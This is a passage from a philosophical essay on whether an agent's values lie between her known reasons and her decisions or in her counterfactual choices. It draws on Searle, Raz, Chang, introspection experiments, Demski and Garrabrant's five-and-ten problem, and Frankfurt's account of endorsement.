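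The process reading avoids this result, because her statement only describes a weighing that still goes on in her. The statement can also be wrong about the weighing. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* distinguishes learning, in which a system's behaviour adapts to its surroundings, from learning about something, which requires the learner to have a correctable representation of that thing. The woman learns about w from the salary test. A year of 50-minute drives might instead change w, and she could then confidently state last year's figure while weighing by a new one.

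### Searle's gap

The best-known account of a space between reasons and decisions is in John Searle's book *Rationality in Action* (2001). In a later article, Searle (2007) describes people as aware of a gap between their reasons, considered as causes, and what they go on to do. An agent making up her mind does not experience her beliefs and desires as enough to determine her choice. A set of lecture notes, *Searle, Chapter One, The Classical Model & Its Weaknesses*, gives his example of someone deciding how to vote, who has to presuppose that her beliefs and desires haven't already fixed her vote. The addict is an exception because he acts without this gap. The abstract of a debate about the book, *The Chinese Rune Argument* (2001), attributes to Searle the strong claim that action without a gap is irrational.

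In a review of Searle's *Rationality in Action*, Tuomela (2002) distinguishes three places where Searle finds a gap: between reasons and decision, between decision and the start of the action, and between starting the action and finishing it. Only the first gap matches the interval where this view places values. A woman who decides on A and then never signs the contract has a different problem, which philosophers call weakness of will.

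Searle defines the gap as the absence of a sufficient cause, while the interval is whatever is present between the known reasons and the decision. But according to Freeman, in *Can rationality be kicked into a gap?*, Searle does place a conscious self in the gap, which chooses one of the reasons and so makes it the cause of what follows. In the job example, the commute moves the woman to act because she chooses to act on it. This is close to the free-choice reading, although Searle is explaining rational action, not locating values.

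Tuomela objects that a successful action does have a sufficient cause. Suppose someone wants fresh air, believes that opening the window will let it in, intends to open the window, and does so. Tuomela argues that, given that she was in control throughout, her whole motivational state was enough to cause the action. But his argument depends on counting her intention as part of the cause, and he grants that her desires and beliefs did not cause the intention. His objection therefore concerns what happens after the decision and does not challenge Searle's account of the step from reasons to decision.

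A more serious doubt is whether the gap is only an experience. *Searle's Rationality in Action* (2014) reports that Searle himself asks whether the gap is real in the brain as well as in the mind. He is willing to give up the usual assumption that a brain's state at one moment determines its state at a later one, but he admits, in Freeman's account, that this does not solve the problem of free will. If that assumption is true, the woman could feel that nothing forces her to take A even though a weighing she can't observe determines her choice. The experience of a gap is therefore consistent with both the process reading and the free-choice reading.

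### Choices where reasons run out

Joseph Raz's argument that the will has an independent role rests on the structure of reasons, so it doesn't depend on how deciding feels. As Bridges (2023) explains in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, Raz thought that people facing a choice normally find several options that reasons support, none more strongly than the others. He therefore rejected the "rationalist" conception, on which people typically do what they think they have most reason to do. He preferred the "classical" conception, on which reasons rule out some options and the will chooses among the rest. In *Incommensurability and agency*, Raz (1999) connects this with goods that are neither better than one another nor equal in value, and concludes that reasons alone can't explain what people want.

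Raz called part of what the will contributes a "thick desire", an attachment that reason permits but does not require. If the woman has such an attachment to her evenings, then her reasons make both jobs eligible and the attachment leads her to choose A. This is close to the interval answer. Raz also said that his account of the will was incomplete. As Elson points out in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, Raz's argument depends on the claim that desires don't themselves provide reasons. If they do, the woman's attachment becomes part of K as soon as she can report it, and the will explains less of her choice.

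*Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) gives a different account of what happens when reasons run out. Suppose someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and judges that neither tastes better to her. If they were equally good, a little whipped cream that improved the pie would make it better than the sorbet. She finds the pie with cream better than the plain pie, but still judges that neither it nor the sorbet tastes better. So the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally good. Chang says they are "on a par", meaning that they really do differ in how good they are, but the difference favours neither. She thinks the same holds for many choices between careers, where a higher salary in law need not make law better than philosophy.

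In the salary test, suppose jobs A and B are on a par whenever B pays between $75,000 and $95,000. The woman may still refuse $81,000 and accept $82,000, but these choices no longer show that w lies between $21,000 and $22,000. Her reasons allowed either choice at both salaries, so the extra $1,000 did not settle which job she should take. A tester who sees only her two choices can't tell this case from the one in which w is $21,500.

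Elson prefers to treat such cases as vague. He wants a comfortable place to read and a short journey to work, and he thinks there may be no determinate answer to how many minutes of commuting he would accept for another square metre of writing space. The woman's wants may be imprecise in the same way. If they are made precise in one way, w is $17,000 and B is better at $81,000, but in another, w is $25,000 and A is better. Each precise version gives w an exact value, so on Elson's view it is true that w has an exact value, although no particular value is determinately correct. Either choice is then acceptable, and we can explain it without any special power of the will.

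Chang thinks there is such a power. She calls the reasons an agent finds already there "given" reasons. When these are on a par, the agent can commit to some feature of an option, and this makes that feature a new reason for taking the option. The woman might commit to having dinner at home, and so come to have most reason to take A. Or she might drift into A because it is easiest or because her parents would like it. Drifting is not irrational, since her given reasons allow A. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang (2009) uses commitments to explain why some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving. She finds it implausible that passive facts about their psychology explain these differences, which seem to express who they are.

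On Chang's account, the woman can report the reason she has created, so it becomes part of K, and only the act of committing remains in the interval between K and her decision. Chang's view of drifting is harder to reconcile with the interval answer. A drifter also gets from K to a decision, and Chang thinks that drifting, too, helps to make someone the agent she is, which makes it harder to say that the drifter's choice expresses no value.

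One of Chang's arguments for commitments is that people often keep deliberating after concluding that neither option is better, and this seems rational. If they were only trying to discover reasons, they would be wasting their time, so perhaps they are creating them. Elson answers that deliberation has ordinary benefits. He once kept searching after finding what looked like the best travel insurance, gained some reassurance, and bought the same policy. Yet nobody should deliberate for long between two bunches of bananas, one riper and one bigger, even if neither is better overall. This seems a good reply to the argument from deliberation, but it doesn't address the argument from whipped cream. Elson also doubts that willing can create reasons at all. Promising someone £10 gives the promiser a reason to pay by changing the facts, while an act of will is supposed to change what the same facts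 count for.

Bridges questions the assumption, shared by Raz and his rationalist opponents, that a complete explanation of an action must say why the agent did it rather than something else. If someone says she drove downtown to get a haircut, that is often all anyone wants to know. A friend may also ask why she didn't take the train, but there isn't always an answer. If Bridges is right, "it saves me an hour a day" can completely explain why the woman took A, and there may be nothing more to find in the interval. However, someone who wants to know what she values is usually asking why she chose A over B, since she could have given a good reason for either. Bridges gives us grounds to accept that this question sometimes has no answer. In those cases, someone who holds the interval answer should say that her choice expressed no value beyond the reasons she gave.

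### Values as inputs

Gordon Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* claims that values are inputs to the process that generates decisions. This claim needs narrowing, because B's salary is also an input and nobody would call it one of the woman's values. Worley's best guess is that values are valence, roughly the positive or negative rating that a brain gives to things, and that valence comes from the brain's attempts to reduce the error in its own predictions. If this is right, her brain rates a 50-minute drive as bad and an evening at home as good, and finding out what she values becomes partly a problem for neuroscience.

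Charlie Steiner objected in a comment that such inputs lie too far below the level of preferences to be called "values". More generally, he complains that Worley's list mixes levels of description, because physics contains no special decision process and anyone who finds one has already begun to describe the world in terms of agents and options. He grants that the brain plausibly computes a single rating of the kind Worley describes, but denies that this rating is what people mean by human values, a term he groups with "preference" and "taste".

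Worley conceded that the notes may overstate the case against preference models, and that neuroscience would be only part of the work. But Worley held that a category such as value typically appears at a high level and is made up of parts at lower levels, so understanding it requires looking at both the high and low levels.

Steiner's objection is good against anyone who describes what lies between reasons and decision purely in terms of neurons. The woman's known reasons are considerations such as an hour a day, and her decision is to take a job. An account of what connects them has to use the same vocabulary, as "She gives her evenings a lot of weight" does, or explain how to translate into it. The process reading can meet this objection if it keeps to such descriptions and leaves open how brains carry out the process.

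Another commenter, Rohin Shah, questioned whether studying the process is worthwhile. He said that modelling what generates a thing can be harder than modelling the thing itself, as evolution is harder to model than humans. Worley agreed that it is harder, but hoped that it would reveal latent preferences before people have occasion to act on them. That would be an advantage over watching what people do.

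### Carroll's regress

In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this, has Achilles write it down as a third premise, and asks why he should accept the conclusion now. Achilles offers another conditional, which becomes a fourth premise, and so on without end.

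The woman can do the same thing with her job offers. She accepts that A gives her another hour a day, that B pays $10,000 more, and that the hour is worth more to her than the money. She can also accept that if all that is so, she should take A, and still not choose. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, makes the related claim that even knowing what one ought to do does not settle what to do. If her value is one more premise, something else seems to be needed to get her from the premises to the choice.

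On the process reading, this objection is easy to answer. A weighing can affect her without her accepting it first, so nothing needs to be added to the list. Wallace (2001) suggests another way people get from reasons to a decision, through a capacity for active self-determination that goes beyond having beliefs and desires and lets them choose in line with their own judgements about their reasons.

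The missing-premise reading can also include Wallace's capacity. Suppose two women both have it and know the same facts about the jobs. One prices the hour at $21,500 a year and takes A, and the other prices it at $4,000 and takes B. Both need something to get from premises to choice, but they differ only in the figure, so it is reasonable to say that their values differ there. However, the reading must then drop the claim that the interval contains only premises, because even after the woman has stated w, she still has to move from her premises to a choice.

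### Noise, habit and bias

Much of what lies between the woman's reasons and her decision is not something anyone would call a value. Suppose w varies from day to day and is normally distributed, with a mean of $21,500 and a standard deviation of $2,000. She would then take B at $82,000 on about 60% of days and at $81,000 on about 40%. If a tester offered her each salary once, on separate days, there would be a 16% chance that she would absurdly accept $81,000 and refuse $82,000. Her original choice is much safer evidence, because at $70,000 she would take A practically every day. The obvious response is to count the average as her value and the variation as noise.

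Averaging doesn't remove a steady bias. Suppose she favours whichever offer she reads first by $3,000, and she has always read A first. The figure of $21,500 then includes $3,000 that has nothing to do with her evenings. If she had read B first, she would have switched to it at about $75,500 instead of $81,500.

Some biases act before the interval begins. Sandis says that the moods of Moody, the grader, explain why certain features of an essay struck him as reasons, so the moods affect what gets into K. But the effect of reading order can't be placed before the interval, because the woman has the same known reasons whichever offer she reads first.

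She could exclude from her values anything she would disown if she learned of it. She would surely disown the $3,000 and probably stand by her hatred of traffic. But this test depends on her counterfactual behaviour, and learning about the bias might change what she cares about. Drawing on Chang's notion of commitment, she could instead count only what she has committed herself to. That excludes reading order, but it also excludes much of what people ordinarily value, since hardly anyone has committed herself to liking quiet streets.

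Habits need a different test. Tuomela says that in routine action the agent need not intervene but still monitors what happens, perhaps unconsciously, so that things go according to plan. A woman who always takes the job nearest home may be acting on a value if she would notice and reconsider when a distant job paid twice as much. If she would keep taking the nearest job whatever the others offered, she more plausibly has only a habit, although she might also care only about distance.

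All of these tests rely on a judgement about which influences count as hers. The counterfactual answer requires a similar judgement to separate choices from mistakes, so although this objection is a reason to improve the interval answer, it doesn't favour the counterfactual one.

### Whether the account collapses into its rival

Let g be the function that takes any set of known reasons to the decision the woman would make on them. The salary test explored g by changing one member of K from $10,000 to $21,000 and then to $22,000, and asking what she would do, though most of these offers never came. One would look for her policy π in the same way. If her values are g, then the interval answer seems to be the counterfactual answer with reasons in place of situations.

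The argument refutes the claim that the interval is just the function g. It doesn't follow that the process reading is false too, because how we find something out can differ from what it consists in. An engineer can measure a wire's resistance by varying the voltage and reading the current, but the wire has that resistance because of its metal, length and thickness. On the process reading, we measure g, and the woman's values make g what it is.

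Two women could have the same g for job offers. One imagines her evenings and weighs them against the money. The other learned from her mother never to drive that far for less than an extra $21,500 a year, and she applies the rule without caring about her evenings. They would make the same choice at every salary. A defender of the counterfactual answer will point to other situations, such as one in which both women learn that the mother was joking. If the rule-follower would then take B and the other woman would not, π contains the difference. The two answers still disagree about these women only if the women would act alike in every possible situation, which may never be true of real people. The disagreement about what values are is therefore real but has few practical consequences.

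The free-choice reading leaves a larger difference. A policy assigns one action to each situation. If the jobs are on a par at $81,000 and nothing about the woman settles which she would take, π has no action to assign. It could assign chances instead, say one half to each job, but those chances would be the same for a woman who goes on to commit to A and for her twin who goes on to commit to B. Chang would say that after they commit, each has a reason that the other lacks. They would also behave differently from then on, so the difference would show in their counterfactual behaviour after they commit, but not in their policies beforehand. On the free-choice reading, the actual choice affects what the woman values, while on the counterfactual answer it only reveals what she already valued.

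The inputs to g and π also differ. A situation includes everything the woman could observe, such as the order of the offers on her desk, and π records how all of it affects her. K contains only what she counts for or against an option. When the order of the offers changes her decision but not her known reasons, the interval answer implies that the order influenced her without being one of her reasons. π alone treats the order of the offers and the length of the drive the same way.

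If *Prediction and Decision* is right, the woman can take both the point of view of someone deciding and that of an observer predicting her. So we can't avoid the dispute by treating the interval as the answer from the first point of view and the policy as the answer from the second. When she wonders whether she would take B at $82,000, she can consult her past choices, or she can consider the offer and make up her mind about it. If the two methods give different results, at least one is wrong about what she would do. To find out which, she would need to know how reliably she can report her own reasons and how she gets from them to a decision.

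## What introspection can tell an agent about its own reasons

Psychologists have tested how well people can report why they chose as they did, and the results don't all agree. Unreliable reports would be a bigger problem for the interval answer than for the counterfactual answer. If the woman says she took job A for the extra hour a day, but made up this reason afterwards, then the hour was not among her known reasons, and it makes no sense to ask what led her from it to her decision. Someone who holds the counterfactual answer could ignore what she says and keep recording her choices.

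### Four identical pairs of stockings

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little ability to report what influences their choices. In their best-known experiment, interviewers pretending to run a consumer survey laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. The woman's $3,000 bias towards whichever offer she reads first would be the same kind of effect.

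In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Eight cues like this one doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third said the words had probably affected them. But the number who said so bore little relation to the number affected. For each expected answer, the experimenters divided the number of students who claimed an influence by their estimate of how many the cue had really influenced, and the results ranged from 0 to 244%.

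People also reported influences that experiments couldn't detect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

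Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people are asked why they responded as they did, they judge what would plausibly cause such a response. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that this one wasn't full of people he disliked. If so, an outsider should be able to guess the causes of his enjoyment about as well as he can report them.

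Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, tested this with women who read the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants judged four of her qualities and said how much each detail had affected each judgement. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such details would affect them. The correlations were:

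| Judgement | Participants' reports with observers' guesses | Participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants were right about what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

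This seems a fair standard, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Each correlation compares averages for only five details, and an average can't show whether a particular woman knew what had swayed her. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at predicting which influences would work. They grant that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies don't show that people can never report such processes accurately.

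### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, and each participant pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including those who said later that they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards confirmed that participants hadn't just been afraid to say that something was odd.

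Some of the explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Others must have been based on the original choice, as when a man praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph he was now holding. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference between the two sets in emotion, detail or certainty.

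This result shows that a confident and detailed explanation may be false. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, on which the explanations of real choices are suspect too, but the result doesn't show that those explanations were false, since someone who remembers her reason can sound just like someone who invents one. Some participants also had only two seconds to look at both faces, and people may have few reasons for preferring one stranger's face to another after so short a look. By contrast, the woman with the two job offers has thought about salaries and commutes, and would notice if someone handed her the contract for job B.

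People seem to detect swaps in Johansson's procedure much more often with an interviewer's help. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) reports that people miss 79.6% of the swaps, but that participants detected the swap in 80% of cases when interviews guided them through their experience of choosing. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but can become aware of it through specific mental acts. This conclusion may be too strong, because to notice a swap, a participant only has to remember which face she chose. A guided interview could help her remember the face without her learning anything new about why she liked it.

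### How well people know their own weights

Adam Morris and colleagues applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard to choices that require weighing one thing against another. In three of the studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, 300 people each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then said how much weight they had given to each attribute. To check these reports, the researchers worked out which weights best fitted each person's choices. In the simplest model, a home with attributes a₁ to a₉ has the value

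V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

and the person picks the home with the higher V. The researchers also fitted models in which people take shortcuts, such as looking at one attribute and ignoring the rest. Only 40% of participants followed the simple model. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they could have counted a true report of a shortcut as a mistake.

The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A correlation ignores scale, so someone with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 who reported 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 would have a correlation of 1. Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between the two sets of weights, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had used a single attribute, which makes a high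 correlation easy to get, but leaving them out lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. People knew less about their shortcuts. Those who had used one were more likely to report it, but this relationship was much weaker than the one between reported and fitted weights.

Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and could earn money for accuracy were worse than the participant at naming the weights. So the participants were not just inferring their weights from their choices in the experiment. They may still have relied on other evidence about themselves. For example, someone who has moved house twice to escape a busy road can tell from those moves that she cares about traffic, without introspecting, and an observer who sees only her choices in the experiment lacks that evidence.

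These findings are compatible with the stockings result. Participants could count each of the nine attributes for or against a home, but hardly anyone would count a position on a table in favour of a pair of stockings. People may accurately report how much weight they give to what they consider, yet fail to notice influences that they would never consider. The woman could then know roughly what an hour is worth to her without knowing anything about the effect of reading order.

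In that case, her report might be better evidence of her values than her choices are. Her choices imply a value of $21,500 for the hour, but $3,000 of this came from reading A first. If she said the hour was worth $18,500, a researcher who compared her report with the fitted figure would record a $3,000 error in the report, although on the interval answer the error is in her choices.

### Causes that are not reasons

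Suppose a shopper says that she chose the rightmost stockings because they were the smoothest. Nisbett and Wilson would say that she is wrong about why she chose them. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, replies that she may be right about her reason and wrong only about how smooth the stockings were. The stockings' position may have made them seem smoother, and she then chose them because they seemed smoother. The position would help to explain her choice without being her reason for it. In a related criticism of the debate over the stockings, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics wrongly expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself.

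Sandis discusses a marketing test in which housewives tried the same detergent in three different boxes, believing it was three detergents. They reported that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the blue box left clothes looking dirty, but they praised the one in the multicoloured box. Sandis says that if they then bought the third, they would do so because they thought it was the better detergent, and the colours of the box would explain why they thought so.

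Sandis also offers a test for whether a reported reason made a difference. If a box would make someone buy the detergent whatever she thought of the contents, her opinion of the contents played no part in her choice. Some reports fail this test. When the psychologist Jonathan Haidt interviewed people about harmless violations of taboos, they gave one reason after another, dropped each when shown that it was irrelevant, and rarely changed their minds. Sandis concludes that these people held their moral beliefs for no reason.

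An interviewer could apply the test to the stockings by telling shoppers beforehand that the four pairs are identical. If they then stopped favouring the last pair, it would seem that they had been choosing it for its supposed quality. Sandis thinks existing evidence already shows that position affects choices by changing what people believe. The stocking experiment doesn't show this, because the interviewers asked for reasons only after each shopper had chosen, and a shopper may have settled on the last pair before finding it smoother.

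This order of events matters for the interval answer. If the shopper chose the last pair because she thought it smoother, then smoothness was one of her known reasons, and position had its effect before the interval. If she thought it smoother only after choosing it, then position acted within the interval, and smoothness was not a known reason, since she could not have reported it before or while deciding.

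Another of Sandis's examples shows a problem with drawing the line here. Frank hires Arno rather than Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. The belief is false and comes from a bias against women that Frank doesn't know he has. Sandis holds that Arno's typing was still Frank's reason. If so, the bias affects what Frank's known reasons are but not how he gets from them to a decision, so on the interval answer it is not one of his values. In a variation that Sandis mentions, Frank thinks the two candidates equally good and believes he is picking a name at random, but his bias determines his choice. Here the bias is in the interval, so it does count as one of his values. It seems odd for the same bias to count in only one of the cases, particularly if Frank never hires a woman in either, and the counterfactual answer can avoid this by treating the two cases alike.

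### Predicting a decision and making one

*Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (National Humanities Center, 2011) discusses Peter Carruthers's theory that people know their own thoughts by interpretation, much as they know other people's. The main difference is that they have extra material to interpret in their own case, such as inner speech and mental images. Sandis objects that reasons for acting are considerations, such as the length of a commute, and that people don't find these by looking inside their own minds. Drawing on the philosopher Richard Moran, he says that people know their reasons because it is up to them to make up their minds, which they do by weighing considerations. If this is right, the woman knows her reason for taking A in a way that she couldn't know anyone else's.

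The difference between predicting and deciding supports this view. In *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi imagines that you volunteer for an experiment in which neuroscientists put a chip in your brain. They tell you they will use it at lunchtime to send you for a walk, without making you do anything out of character. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk. But to walk intentionally, you still have to decide to, by considering what makes a walk worth taking.

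In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White describes a friend who has come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that he should save it or repair his house, but insists he is only making a prediction. He may well be right about what he will do, but he is speculating about something that is his to decide.

Isaac Levi, developing an argument of Wolfgang Spohn's, made the stronger claim that "deliberation crowds out prediction". White explains the argument with someone who is deciding whether to get up and thinks she will probably stay in bed. If she counts this against staying and so decides to get up, she is no longer likely to stay, and her reason for getting up is gone. Counting it in favour of staying makes no more sense, since it is up to her whether the prediction comes true. White accepts that such a probability has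 no place in the person's deliberation about this choice. Levi goes further and holds that she can't assign probabilities to her options at all while she is deliberating about them.

One of Hieronymi's cases counts against this further claim. Your best friend is certain that you will decide to adopt a child, and you trust her judgement of you, so you become certain too. But you haven't made this momentous decision, because you don't yet see the reasons for adopting in the way she expects you to. As you come to see them, you have no reason to become less confident in her prediction. Assigning probabilities to your own choices can also be useful, as in the game with the predictor, where leaning towards C made B look better.

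Hieronymi thinks that people who find certainty incompatible with deciding confuse being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a fatal illness, whatever she does. The outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in her deciding whether to fall ill. In the adoption case, you are certain of the outcome, but it will happen only through your decision, so you still have to decide.

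White points out that Levi's argument also allows you to predict your later choices. In one of his examples, you would like to ring your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel to her. The philosopher Berislav Marušić would object that what you say is up to you, and that predicting it from evidence evades a decision you should be making. White replies that a resolution you make now may not last once the call begins. You can admit this, accept that you would be responsible for what you said, and send an email instead.

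White doesn't think every use of such predictions is acceptable. Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now, while it will make him popular. He had already judged that popularity was no good reason for betraying his friend, and his prediction, even if accurate, doesn't make it a better one.

Suppose a woman thinks that dinner with her children matters more than any salary, but predicts, on good evidence, that she would take job B for $90,000. If she would take it, the counterfactual answer counts this as evidence that she values the money more, unless the choice would be a mistake. Hieronymi would call the choice weakness of will, because the woman would not be deciding on the considerations she believes are strongest. The interval answer can agree with Hieronymi only if it treats weakness, like noise and reading order, as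 something in the interval that is not a value.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe what can go wrong when an agent reasons about its own choice as one more fact about the world. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. Since it keeps whatever it takes, U always equals A. The agent is a computer program that knows its own code and the rule for U. It spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form

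"If A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

This looks like a sensible program. One would expect it to find no proof that $5 is better, and to take the $10. But consider the statement P: "If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0." In the logic that the agent uses, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So when A is not 10, any statement that begins "if A = 10" is true. The argument then runs as follows:

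1. Suppose that there is a proof of P, and that the agent has time to find it.
2. P puts the value of taking $5 at 5 and the value of taking $10 at 0, so the agent takes $5.
3. It therefore ends up with $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. It doesn't take $10, which makes the second half of P true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this too, because it knows its own code and the rule for U.
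6. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
7. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. But it needed to know that it would get $10 if it took $10, which is a claim about acting differently in the same situation. P is not a claim of this kind, and thinking for longer would not help. The second half of P is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent doesn't take the $10 because it has proved P.

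Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, this is 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant consider leaving the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, since a cosmic ray might always damage its circuits. But then the agent may expect the unusual act to come with damaged circuits and their other effects. An agent that always takes the left-hand path because it fears what would happen if it were broken and went right has made much the same mistake.

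A better remedy is to make the agent try each act now and then, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what each one leads to. Even this can mislead the agent. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. One random theft might do the agent little harm, because the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may treat it as an anomaly. But an agent that stole as a matter of policy would not get the job.

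People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is absurd but harmless, because it still makes taking the $5 look bad. Demski and Garrabrant take the contrast to show that human decision-making does something nobody yet understands.

The example also suggests why the woman can't simply observe her decision before she makes it. If she always took the job she predicted she would take, either prediction would come true, so there would be no fact for her to find before she made one. If she always did the opposite, every prediction she acted on would be false. Normally her choice depends on the salaries and the commutes, and she can predict it from these only by considering how much each matters to her. But once she has done that, she has usually made up her mind. Hieronymi grants this, which is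 why her example of certainty before a decision relies on a friend's word. The woman's sister could likewise tell her that she will take A. The woman might be right to believe her, but she would still have to find her own reasons for taking it.

### Evidence of a value or part of one

On the counterfactual answer, introspection can only be evidence of what an agent values. If the woman says that she would take B at $82,000, her report doesn't make it true that she would, and we should trust it only as far as her past reports have been accurate. Morris and colleagues' results are a reason to trust what she says about time and money, while the stocking experiment is a reason to give her the offers in a different order and see whether she changes her mind. If she answers by making up her mind, her answer can also change what she would do, which makes it weaker evidence than it seems of what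 her policy was before the question.

The interval answer gives introspection a larger role. The hour is a known reason partly because the woman can say, before or while deciding, that it counts in favour of A. The same isn't true of what leads her from her known reasons to a decision. If her value is a weighing, she can be wrong about it, and her report is evidence, as it is for the counterfactual answer. If her value instead lies in a choice that her reasons left open, she has nothing to observe until she chooses.

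In the experiments with stockings and faces, people gave their reasons after choosing, so the results bear less directly on known reasons than they first appear to. An experimenter could instead ask shoppers to describe each pair of stockings before they pick one. A shopper who called the last pair smoother would then have smoothness among her known reasons, even though the pairs were identical. But asking her might change which pair she chose, so the experimenter would have to compare her with shoppers who had chosen without describing anything.

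## Accounts that put values somewhere else

Both answers seem to imply that the woman who puts dinner with her children above any salary, but would take job B for $90,000, values the money more. If she nevertheless values dinner more, her values must be somewhere else. Candidates include the motives she endorses, the way she divides up her options, her mind as a whole, and a quantity she can only infer.

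### Endorsement

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay, reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson 1982), describes three drug addicts. All three have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it weakened. Frankfurt calls the third a wanton. He may want the drug and also want to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

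Frankfurt explains the difference by desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the drug, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves him to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. The unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to be his will, the willing addict wants his craving to be his will, and the wanton has no second-order volition. Someone can also want to have a desire without having a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them better, without ever wanting to act on it.

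Frankfurt was writing about free will and personhood, but his distinction between first-order and second-order desires suggests an account on which an agent values what she wants to be moved by. On this account, the unwilling addict values abstinence, because he wants to be moved by his desire to refrain rather than by his craving. Anyone who recorded only when he took the drug would conclude the opposite. So would anyone who looked for his values in whatever leads him from his known reasons to his decision, because he has excellent reasons to refrain and the craving leads him to take the drug anyway.

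A defender of the counterfactual answer can point out that an addict's policy covers more than taking drugs. For example, the unwilling addict would accept a cure that the willing addict would refuse. The wanton is harder to place, because he might also accept a cure if someone offered it when his desire to refrain happened to be stronger than his desire for the drug. Frankfurt also allows that a wanton can reason skilfully about how to get what he wants.

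The main objection to Frankfurt is that a second-order volition is only another desire. *Free Agency* (Watson 1975) argues that someone who can be indifferent to which of his first-order desires wins can be just as indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins, and that adding a third order only repeats the problem. Frankfurt anticipated this and held that a person can stop the series by identifying decisively with a first-order desire. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he has decided that there are no further questions to ask about it. Watson calls this arbitrary, since refusing to go any higher doesn't explain why the last desire is more the man's own than the others. He seems to be right, because if decisiveness is what matters, a man can be decisive about working without having any desire about his desires.

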